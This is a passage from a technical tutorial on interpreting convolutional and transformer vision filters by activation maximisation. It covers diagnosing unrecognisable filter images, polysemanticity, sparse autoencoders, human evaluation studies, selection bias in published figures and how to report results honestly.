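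A rate of 26% is still far above the 1% expected from randomly chosen photographs. Perhaps the beards look a little like curly fur, or some of the generated images also include furry animals. A low rate therefore shows that a description is poor, though it may still be related to the filter.

On ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method for describing filters. The comparison is biased toward the new method because Ji and colleagues discard every description whose rate is below the initial average and then recompute the average, which always raises it unless all the rates are equal. For example, rates of 90%, 80%, 30% and 20% average 55%, and discarding the lower two raises the average to 85%. Without this verification step, the new method's average was 73%, still higher than 58%, though some of the difference may come from selecting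 filters that are easier to describe.

The test also depends on the image generator. The average rate was 75% for a network trained on satellite images, compared with 84% for one trained on photographs of places. Ji and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the difference between real aerial images and generated ones. A generator can also bring back the problem of the cow, since its pictures of cows will often include grass. If suitable photographs exist, you can compute the same rate with them instead of generated pictures.

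Ji and colleagues compute the activation rate only for pictures that match the description. To find out whether each part of "curly dense coat" matters, you would also need pictures of straight coats and thin ones. If straight, dense coats had an activation rate of 95%, the filter would be responding to dense fur, and "curly" should be dropped from the description.

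## When a filter's images show nothing recognisable

Either the procedure or the filter can make a filter image unrecognisable. It makes sense to check the procedure first, because it is easier to check and its faults can look like nearly any problem with the filter. Any of the causes below could explain why Gildenblat didn't get faces from some filters in the face detector.

### Runs that never start

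A rectifier replaces a filter's negative sums with zero. Suppose the sum is −0.4 at every position of the starting image. The activation is then zero, and so is its gradient, because a tiny change to a pixel leaves the sums negative. Typically, the activation stays at exactly zero throughout the run, and the finished picture still looks like the starting noise.

The filter may be dead, or the starting image may not have activated it. You can check by recording the filter's highest activation over a large collection of photographs. If some of them activate it, you can start from one of those, or from noise with more contrast. You can also maximise s instead of the activation, since s usually has a gradient even when it is negative. In many libraries you do this by choosing the layer just before the rectifier.

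If no photograph activates the filter, it is dead for practical purposes. Maximising s may still produce a picture, even a striking one, but it shows a pattern the weights would match, not something the network responds to in use.

### Poor runs and wrong objectives

The next possible causes to check are too few steps, which the doubling test detects, and an unsuitable constraint, which you can check by repeating a few runs with different constraints. If a filter image activates the filter much less than the best photographs do, that is also a sign of a poor run.

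The objective can also be wrong for the filter. Suppose a filter without a rectifier outputs 10 at the centre of a face and −3 at each of the eight neighbouring positions, because training penalised off-centre detections. The mean of these nine values is −1.6. A blank image that gives zero everywhere has a higher mean, so a run that maximises the mean will remove the face. Maximising the output at the centre position instead will keep it.

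Vision transformers contain more extreme cases. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes detectors in early layers that tend to respond to a particular row, column or patch of the image. If the response depends only on position, no filter image can show it. You can find such a detector by averaging its activation maps over many unrelated photographs, because the average will be bright in one place.

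Another detector responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits inside one patch of the transformer's grid. Most recipes include random shifts, which would keep splitting the corner across patches, so it is worth repeating a few runs without shifts.

### Patterns without an everyday name

If the runs produce similar images and the photographs that activate the filter most strongly look alike, the filter may respond to a texture or contrast that has no common name. People and programs can also give the same pattern different names. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) reports a filter that a person had described as "horizontal lines" and the paper's program labelled "crosswalk".

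Looking at the small patch of the photograph with the highest activation helps. In the transformer study, features in early layers seemed meaningless until the researchers did this. Features in the middle layers were harder to interpret. Some responded to the narrow space between two objects and others to geometric constructs such as vanishing points, both of which a person looking for an object would probably miss.

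You can describe a filter instead of naming it if the description makes testable predictions. For a suspected curve detector, you can draw the same curve at many angles and plot the activation against the angle. Researchers did this for detectors in the second layer of a transformer, and each one responded consistently to a specific angle. A flat plot would have meant that the detectors were not sensitive to the direction of the curve.

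### Filters with several meanings

A polysemantic filter responds strongly to unrelated things. The best-known example in *Feature Visualization* is unit 55 in layer mixed4e of GoogLeNet. With a diversity term, its images showed cats, foxes and cars. A single run without that term might show any of these, or an unrecognisable mixture.

You can test whether a filter is polysemantic by sorting the photographs that activate it most strongly into named groups, then checking whether new photographs that fit each name also activate it. If "cat" and "car" both pass, it helps to look for something the two have in common before calling the filter polysemantic. Bau and colleagues found a GoogLeNet filter that responded to jets and to white ellipsoids. One description may cover both, since a jet's fuselage is often a long white shape. Photographs of white ovals that aren't aircraft, and of dark aircraft,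 would help to decide.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for names. A language model proposes a description, an image generator draws it, and the resulting activation guides the next proposal. The program keeps the whole history, so you can see whether quite different descriptions reached high activations. It isn't limited to a fixed list of words, but it can only find what the generator can draw.

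### Filters that matter when they are low

Some filters may be active on most images and low only when a certain thing appears. The photographs that activate such a filter most have little in common, while those that activate it least share a theme. You can look at the least-activating photographs and run gradient ascent on −a(x), the negative of the filter's activation. Gildenblat found off-centre faces this way.

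The more often a filter outputs zero after a rectifier, the less information a zero carries. If it outputs zero for 95% of photographs, its low values are unlikely to be the useful signal. A picture that pushes s from −1 to −20 shows what suppresses the filter, but if later layers receive only the rectified output, both values reach them as zero.

### Meanings shared among filters

A layer can also represent a concept through a combination of filters. Suppose a layer has four filters, A to D, and represents six concepts, each of which activates a different pair of filters with a value of 1. A cat activates A and B, a car activates A and C, and a boat activates A and D. Filter A alone then looks polysemantic because it responds to all three. But the sum A + B is 2 for a cat and at most 1 for any other single concept, so maximising the sum would single out the cat.

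The scheme fails when several concepts appear together. An image with a cat (filters A and B) and the concept that uses C and D activates all four filters. So does an image with a car (A and C) and the concept that uses B and D, so the activations don't show which pair is present. A network can therefore store more concepts than it has filters only if few of them appear at once. Researchers call this way of storing concepts superposition, and it is a leading explanation for polysemantic filters.

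Bau and colleagues showed that a layer's information doesn't depend on having nameable filters. They applied a random rotation to the outputs of the 256 filters in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new output was a mixture of all the old ones. If the next layer undoes the rotation, the network gives exactly the same answers, yet the number of distinct concepts that matched an output fell by 80%. Trained filters therefore match concepts far more often than random mixtures do, so there is still reason to examine single filters.

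Many filters can also share one concept. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that more than 146 of 2,048 units in a ResNet-50 were labelled "dog". Each may respond to a different aspect of dogs, and some may be hard to name.

Setting the outputs of a group of filters to zero can show whether the group matters. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) did this in VGG-16 in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. When they removed the four most important filters for "ski resort", accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where chance is 50%. These four filters detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Filters that were important to only one class, or to none, matched concepts less well, so a filter whose images show nothing recognisable may contribute little to classification.

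### Feature dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders try to recover shared concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's outputs x as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. A common version computes

z = TopK(W₁(x − b)), x̂ = W₂z + b,

where TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the offset b so that x̂ is close to x. Each entry of z, usually called a feature, can then take the place of a filter in activation maximisation. A feature outside the top k has a zero gradient, so it may be necessary to maximise its value before the selection.

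The 2025 transformer study compared such features with single neurons. For each layer, raters saw 640 examples without knowing which were features and which were neurons, and answered yes, maybe or no when asked if each was interpretable. Both the researchers and 16 non-experts rated the features higher than the neurons in all layers.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, trained dictionaries on six vision transformers, with ten times as many features as the layer has neurons. At most 2.5% of the features were dead, but only 50% to 84% had a reasonably close match in a second dictionary trained from a different random start. A feature that appears in just one dictionary is weak evidence about the network. Both studies used transformers, so for a small convolutional detector like dlib's you would have to train and test a dictionary yourself.

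### Measuring what people recognise

Whether a filter's images are recognisable is a human judgement, so the number of recognisable filters depends on whom you ask and how. Colin and colleagues recruited about 440 people online and analysed roughly 13,400 answers from the 377 who passed their quality checks.

For each feature, participants saw a MACO image, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps showing where the feature was active. In one task, they clicked on the spot in a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. A click scored 50 if the spot had average activation and 100 if it had the strongest. In the other task, they wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. CLIP then compared each description with crops from the nine photographs.

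The two models trained on labelled photographs had median click scores of 80 and 86, and the other four scored between 71 and 80. DINOv2, which learned from photographs without labels, received the highest average confidence, 3.68, but had the lowest click score and the second-lowest description score. People's confidence can therefore mislead even when you compare averages over hundreds of features.

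Colin and colleagues show examples of features that people named confidently but wrongly. They don't report how often this happened. They also acknowledge that CLIP is an imperfect way to score descriptions, so a good description could get a low score.

You can measure how often confident names are wrong for your own filters by collecting names with confidence ratings, then testing the names on photographs. If people gave 80 names a confidence of 4 or 5, and 20 of those fail the test, 25% of the confident names are wrong.

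They also found a problem with the older task in which people choose between two photographs. They replaced the reference photographs that strongly activate a unit with ones from the middle of its activation range, which should have left people guessing. Participants were still right 53% of the time for one network and 60% for another, apparently because they could use the low-activation photographs to rule out an answer. Scores from that task can therefore overstate how well people understand a filter.

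### What share of filters has a name?

The published shares range widely, partly because each study defines a match differently.

| Study | Units | What counts as a match | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 2014 | Each layer of two AlexNet-style networks | One free description fits over 75% of the strongest images | About 60% |
| Bau and colleagues, 2017 | Last convolutional layer of AlexNet | People accept another person's description | 76% |
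| Bau and colleagues, 2017 | Same layer | People also accept the program's label | 54% |
| Dorszewski and colleagues, 2025 | Last layer studied in ResNet-50 | Score above the layer's average | 44% |
| *A Case Study on Concept Induction*, 2026 | 64 neurons in a dense layer of InceptionV3 | At least 80% of images of the concept activate the neuron | 50% |

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) let online workers describe filters in any words they liked. Bau and colleagues' program chose labels from a list of 1,197 concepts. In the first layer of AlexNet, people accepted human descriptions for 57 of 96 filters, but accepted the program's label for only 37% of those 57. The list had too few words for simple colours and textures, so it had no good match for many filters that people could describe.

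Longer lists of concepts give more matches. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021) describes a method that adds logical combinations to the list, such as "dog or fur". The best score can only stay the same or rise as the list grows, even if the filter's activations are random. Running the same search on shuffled activations would show how much of the gain is due to chance.

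The threshold for a match matters just as much. *Network Dissection* marks the 0.5% of positions where a filter is most active and compares them with the area a concept covers. It divides the overlap by the area covered by either, and counts a match if the result is more than 4%. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this threshold as surprisingly low and unexplained.

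Whether 4% is low depends on the concept's size. The table assumes that every image has labels for the concept.

| Concept covers | Highest possible score | Share of the marked area that must lie on the concept to reach 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of all pixels | 100% | 8% |
| 5% | 10% | 42% |
| 20% | 2.5% | Impossible |

A filter can pass for a small concept even when 92% of the area it marks lies outside that concept, while even a perfect detector of a large concept fails. A useful detector can also have a modest score. In the 2020 study, which marked the top 1% of positions, one filter scored only 9% for "airplane", but a simple cut-off on its activation separated aircraft from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy.

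Some thresholds almost fix in advance the share of units that count as nameable. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, matched units to a list of 20,000 words and kept those that scored above their layer's average. About half of a layer's units will usually pass such a rule, however clear they are. They chose the rule to make layers comparable, not to count nameable units. They also cite a user study in which 20% to 30% of neurons had no simple label.

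In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026), 32 neurons passed with concepts from one collection of photographs, compared with 19 in earlier work that used another collection. The network was also different, so the gain may not come from the concepts. The rule for passing is also lenient. One neuron passed as "snowy mountain" because 95% of images of snowy mountains activated it, although 53% of other images did too.

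### One filter from start to verdict

Suppose filter 212 of 512 in a late layer of a classifier gives a grey-brown tangle in all ten runs. The measurements in this example are invented.

| Check | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 photographs | Highest activation 42, above zero for 9% of them | The filter isn't dead |
| Doubling to 2,048 steps | Activation rises 1%, to 61 | The run has probably finished |
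| Other constraints, no random shifts | Same tangle, activation 58 | The constraints aren't the main cause |
| One position instead of the mean | One patch of the same tangle | The objective isn't the cause |
| Crops from the 60 strongest photographs | 14 wicker, 11 fur, 9 gravel, 26 other things | Four descriptions to test |
| Share of zero outputs | 91% | A low-value explanation is unlikely |

The four descriptions are wicker, fur, gravel, and dense texture of any kind. One rater chose "wicker" with a confidence of 4 out of 5. For each description, you collect 50 new photographs that fit it and 50 that don't, and decide in advance that a fitting photograph must give a higher activation than a non-fitting one in at least 80% of comparisons. The results are 61% for wicker, 57% for fur, 60% for gravel and 66% for dense texture, each plus or minus about 11 percentage points. The filter may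 slightly prefer dense textures, but none of the descriptions passes, so the rater was wrong about wicker. The filter doesn't qualify as polysemantic, because that would require at least two unrelated descriptions to pass.

Setting filter 212 to zero lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point on any class. You then train a sparse autoencoder with 5,120 features on the layer. The filter contributes at most 3% of any feature's squared output weights. The features it contributes to most respond to woven surfaces, animal fur and pebbles, and a second dictionary contains close matches for all three. The filter seems to play a small part in several concepts that other filters mostly represent.

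The verdict for filter 212 on its own is "no concept found", which is right when the filter is alive, the runs have finished, other constraints and objectives don't help, and every reasonable description has failed on new photographs. It applies only to the descriptions you tried, so you might still find a concept with a longer list or a better guess. If you haven't finished checking the procedure, "undetermined" is more accurate. If a description passes but has no short name, the description itself is the finding, even if it is as awkward as "the gap between two upright objects".

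## Which filters to show and what to report

Filters with the verdict "no concept found" seldom appear in published figures. Gildenblat's post on the face detector, for example, shows selected filters and covers the others in one sentence.

Suppose 12 of the 45 filters in a layer give a clear face and the figure shows only those 12. A reader who takes the figure as typical will think all the filters give faces, when only 27% do. Captioning it "selected filters" doesn't fix this, because the figure would look the same if the layer had 13 filters or 500.

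### What published work does

Sometimes the code selects which filters to show. A later version of the script from Chollet's 2016 tutorial, Keras' *conv_filter_visualization.py*, drops filters at two points, although the tutorial has a section headed "Visualize all the filters!". The script skips any filter whose activation is zero at any step, including the first, which removes both dead filters and working filters whose starting image didn't activate them. It then sorts the remaining images by final activation and keeps the highest, as many as fill the largest possible square grid. According to a comment in the code, the filters with the highest values are "assumed to be better-looking".

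The script's default layer, in VGG16, has 512 filters. If 62 of them stay at zero, the program draws 441 of the remaining 450 images in a 21 × 21 grid. The grid is full, so readers can't see from it that 71 filters are missing. The ranking also favours filters that generally produce large values, even if their images are tangled.

An older version of the script seems to have been much stricter. The GitHub user kgrm adapted the script for a network trained on faces and left in comments about scanning the first 200 of 512 filters and keeping the best 64. The adaptation also includes code to write the number and activation of every kept filter to a text file. Recording these values is a good habit, but the posted code would crash before writing them, because it stores two values per filter and later tries to read three.

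fchollet's replacement from 2020 simply shows the first 64 filters of a layer. In most layers the numbering means nothing, so these are nearly as good as a random sample. GoogLeNet is an exception, because each of its larger layers joins the outputs of several branches, and the first 64 filters may all come from one branch.

Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-defined Filters*, disclose that they picked their filter images by hand to illustrate the variation and character of the features in different layers. Their network contains only 16 different spatial filters, all fixed edge detectors, and learns how to mix their outputs. The images support their conclusion that such a network can learn complex features, since a few examples are enough to show this. But they also observe more variety in models trained on a collection of mixed objects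 than in models trained on flowers. Hand-picked images are poor evidence for that difference, because the variety they show depends on who picked them.

The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows every unit in layers 3a to 5b of GoogLeNet. Six of the nine layers have four labelled examples, such as billiard balls or dog snouts, and the reader can click through to all the others. The commentary also covers bad results, such as a unit in layer 4e that responds to both turtle shells and fretted instruments, and images for layer 5b that are "mostly nonsensical collages". The appendix gives no counts, but readers could make their own from the full set of images.

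Szabó and colleagues put about 30,000 images online, covering 7,280 filters in four versions of their network. They chose striking examples for the paper and, because "there is a thin line between highlighting and cherry-picking", they ask readers to browse the full set. They also print the first four filters from every seventh layer, before and after retraining, as a sample they didn't select by eye. Because the network's layers come in groups of six, a step of seven moves one place along the group each time, so the sample covers every kind of layer.

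Even so, they should have given a count when they reported that, after retraining on two small collections of photographs, the images of two filters were "very often" impossible to tell apart. Readers can check this against the images online, but would first have to decide how many cases count as "very often".

Bladon and Bent print the images from all 35 runs, five for each of seven brain regions, with the predicted activation below each image and a star on the highest in each column. They also disclose in the caption which image for the face area was replaced, so a reader can ignore it and judge by the other four.

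### Selection before the first run

Even a complete set of images can make the method look better than it is if someone chose the network for its clear images. Szabó and colleagues used GoogLeNet because it still seemed to give the most easily interpreted images, though they knew of no explanation for this. Many studies in this field use the same network, so their images are probably clearer than those most people will get from their own networks.

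The choice of layer has a similar effect. The appendix recommends layer 4c of GoogLeNet as the most rewarding, and a figure from 4c gives a very different impression from one from 5b. The clearest layer also depends on the training data. In the networks that Szabó and colleagues retrained, the top layers were the easiest to interpret.

People also choose settings by looking at the results. Szabó and colleagues maximised the average over the map because that worked better for them than the centre position, whereas Gildenblat got his faces with the centre position. Tuning is fine, but the filters used for it will look better than the rest. It is safer to tune on a few filters and leave them out of the counts, or to tune on a neighbouring layer.

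### Choosing the best run

With ten runs per filter, you also have to choose which runs to show. Suppose again that 12 of 45 filters give a clear face in at least one of their ten runs, and that these 12 average four clear faces each. That makes 48 clear faces among 450 images. The share of faces in the figure depends on which images you print.

| | Best run of each filter | All ten runs |
|---|---|---|
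| The 12 chosen filters | 12 of 12 (100%) | 48 of 120 (40%) |
| All 45 filters | 12 of 45 (27%) | 48 of 450 (11%) |

Both figures in the bottom row are accurate, but they measure different things. About 27% of the filters can produce a face within ten runs, and about 11% of runs produce one. Someone who plans to run each filter once needs the second figure. The top left figure combines both selections and overstates that rate ninefold.

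Picking the best run by eye can also produce faces for filters that have nothing to do with faces. Suppose people see a face in 5% of the images made for such filters. With ten runs per filter, the chance that at least one looks like a face is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, so 33 such filters would add about 13 faces to the figure. You can measure this effect by mixing in images from a copy of the network with random weights and applying the same selection to them.

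Bladon and Bent recommend choosing representative images by inspection instead of by activation. That makes a better illustration but introduces this bias. For a figure meant to show typical results, a rule that doesn't depend on how the images look is better. The simplest is to print the first run of every filter.

### When a hand-picked figure is enough

A figure that explains how a method works, or supports a claim that something exists, can use whichever filter shows it best. Carloni's image for the class "llama" contained the diamond-shaped mesh of metal fences, which often appear in photographs of llamas. That image is enough to suspect that the network uses fences as a cue, even without images for the other 999 classes. Tests on photographs can then confirm or reject the suspicion.

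Claims with words such as "most", "often" or "more than" describe a whole layer or compare two, so they need all the filters or a random sample. *Feature Visualization* includes a figure of random mixtures of filters, with a note that the directions were "hand-picked for interpretability", which is fine for an illustration. The paper also states that such mixtures often seem interpretable, though less often than single filters do. The hand-picked figure can't support that claim because it is about rates.

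### Drawing a random sample

For a layer of 45 filters, you can print all of them. For a larger layer, a random sample makes a smaller figure and still lets you make estimates about the whole layer. A program should draw the filter numbers before you make any images, and the figure should include every filter drawn, even dead ones. If you replace a grey image with a more interesting one, the sample is no longer random.

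Suppose you draw 20 filters and 8 give recognisable images, so the share p is 0.4. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here z² is 3.84. The first part is 0.4 + 0.096 = 0.496, the part after ± is 1.96 × √(0.012 + 0.0024) = 0.235, and the divisor is 1.192. The interval therefore runs from 0.261/1.192 to 0.731/1.192, or about 22% to 61%.

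That is wide, but far more informative than a hand-picked figure, which is compatible with almost any share. Larger samples narrow it slowly.

| Filters drawn | Recognisable | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 22% to 61% |
| 50 | 20 | 28% to 54% |
| 100 | 40 | 31% to 50% |
| 200 | 80 | 33% to 47% |

A sample of 20 is too small to compare two layers unless they differ greatly. If another layer gives 12 out of 20, its interval is 39% to 78%, which overlaps a lot with the first interval. If no image in the sample is recognisable, the true share could still be as high as 16%.

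The formula assumes that the layer is much larger than the sample. If you draw 20 filters out of 45, you have seen almost half of the layer, and the interval shrinks to roughly 26% to 56%. The interval covers only chance variation in which filters were drawn, so a larger sample won't resolve a disagreement between two people about which images are recognisable.

### The case against visual evidence

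Some critics think better sampling isn't enough. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that a vivid picture can make people feel strongly that they understand a network, whether or not it represents the network faithfully. Looking through pictures encourages cherry-picking, deliberate or not, and researchers can see what they already believe, as in a Rorschach test. They also make many small decisions, such as which filters to drop, and each one is a chance to make the results look more convincing.

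They also object to the kind of claim that usually accompanies the pictures, such as "There is an image that strongly activates this neuron, and it looks like an eye." This claim is technically falsifiable, but it predicts very little about what the network does. A strong hypothesis in their sense would be, for example, that disabling the neurons that respond to curves lowers accuracy on round objects, and that disabling the more selective ones lowers it more. The researcher would also state the rival explanation, that combinations of neurons matter more than single ones, and what result would favour it.

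One of their examples, taken from Ferenc Huszár, is a hypothetical neuron that responds to images of random noise. Its activation is the probability density of the image under a Gaussian distribution. The density is highest at plain grey, so gradient ascent ends with a grey square. But actual noise images are far from grey. With 10,000 pixels and a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly all of them lie at a distance of about 10 from it. The grey square is the correct maximum but a bad description of the images the neuron responds to, and someone counting failed runs would probably include it.

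Leavitt and Morcos also doubt that filters with a clear meaning are the important ones. In their experiments, networks trained to make their neurons less class-selective did about as well, and sometimes better. The evidence they cite is mixed, though. In language models, disabling neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than disabling less selective ones. Still, if recognisable filters aren't reliably more important, a figure that omits the unrecognisable ones may omit much of what the network uses.

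*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small language models, fixed its numerical thresholds before the analysis. It considered thresholds based on feature visualisation but rejected them as "not falsifiable". The reasoning is that a claim has failed if it misses a threshold set in advance, and nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker one.

Even critics such as Leavitt and Morcos accept that intuition is a necessary first step, and that a method can suggest a hypothesis for other methods to test. Some researchers use filter images more modestly, as labels. Like a variable name in a program, a picture of a curve is easier to remember than "unit 97", and using it as a label doesn't imply that it describes everything the unit does.

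Another answer is to make stronger claims. *Zoom In* (2020), an essay by Olah and colleagues, proposes studying the connections between neurons to find meaningful algorithms in the weights. Anyone can check the weights to test a claim that a curve detector gets its input from detectors of short lines. One summary of *Zoom In* praises it for "specific, concrete, testable claims", but this supports studying connections more than it supports the pictures. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates causal claims as more falsifiable than visual ones, but argues that a properly testable claim needs a stable unit, predictable effects from intervening on it, and clear criteria for success, and that current methods often fall short.

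The criticism that filter images are not falsifiable seems too sweeping. It applies to a single picture with a story attached, but you can also make a prediction in advance that could fail, such as that two raters, working separately, will give matching names to at least half of 50 randomly drawn filters. If the prediction holds, you have learned something about how recognisable the images are, but you still need to test the filters on photographs or disable them to learn how the network uses them.

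### What to report

Telling readers what you left out solves most of the problems above. The table is a filled-in example report for layer 6 of the dlib face detector. The settings are one reasonable choice, and the results are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Network and layer | dlib face detector, layer 6, 45 filters |
| Objective | Activation at the centre position, before negative values become zero |
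| Constraints | Fourier coordinates, decorrelated colours, jitter up to 16 pixels, scaling by 0.95 to 1.05, rotation up to 5° |
| Image and optimiser | 160 × 160 pixels, Adam, learning rate 0.05, 32-bit precision |
| Tuning | On layer 5 only |
| Steps | 1,024 (the last doubling raised the activation by 1.3%, median of ten random filters) |
| Restarts | 10 per filter, 450 runs in total |
| Seeds | 100 × filter number + run number |
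| Rule for choosing filters | All 45 in the figure |
| Rule for choosing runs | First run of each filter in the figure, all ten in the archive |
| Agreement score P | 0.78 with aligned correlation, 0.85 with DreamSim (means over 43 live filters) |
| Clear single faces | 48 of 450 images, from 12 filters (two raters, kappa 0.74) |
| One named concept, confirmed on photographs | 11 filters |
| Confirmed description without a short name | 6 filters |
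| Mixed: two or more unrelated descriptions confirmed | 4 filters |
| No concept found | 19 filters |
| Failed: runs still not converged, verdict undetermined | 3 filters |
| Dead on 50,000 photographs | 2 filters |
| All images | Link to an archive with the images, activations, seeds and code |

The last six counts, from named to dead, add up to 45, so no filter is left out. Twelve filters produced a clear face, but only 11 have a confirmed name. The other one failed the test on photographs, which the images alone would not have shown, and was counted under "no concept found".

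The seed rule gives every run its own starting noise, which avoids bias from shared noise when filters are compared. Bladon and Bent also publish their seeds (42, 1042, 2042, 3042 and 4042), but they use the same five for every brain region. The report should state the numerical precision because it affects how exactly runs repeat.

This takes little computing for a small layer. At an assumed 100 steps per second, 450 runs of 1,024 steps take about 77 minutes. A contact sheet of 45 rows with ten small images each fits in a single file. Its rows should be in filter-number order, because sorting by activation or appearance puts the best images where people look first.

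If there is only room for a few images, the caption can still give the total number of filters and the selection method: "We show 12 of 45 filters, chosen because at least one of ten runs showed a clear face. For each filter, we picked the best run by eye. All 450 images are in the archive."
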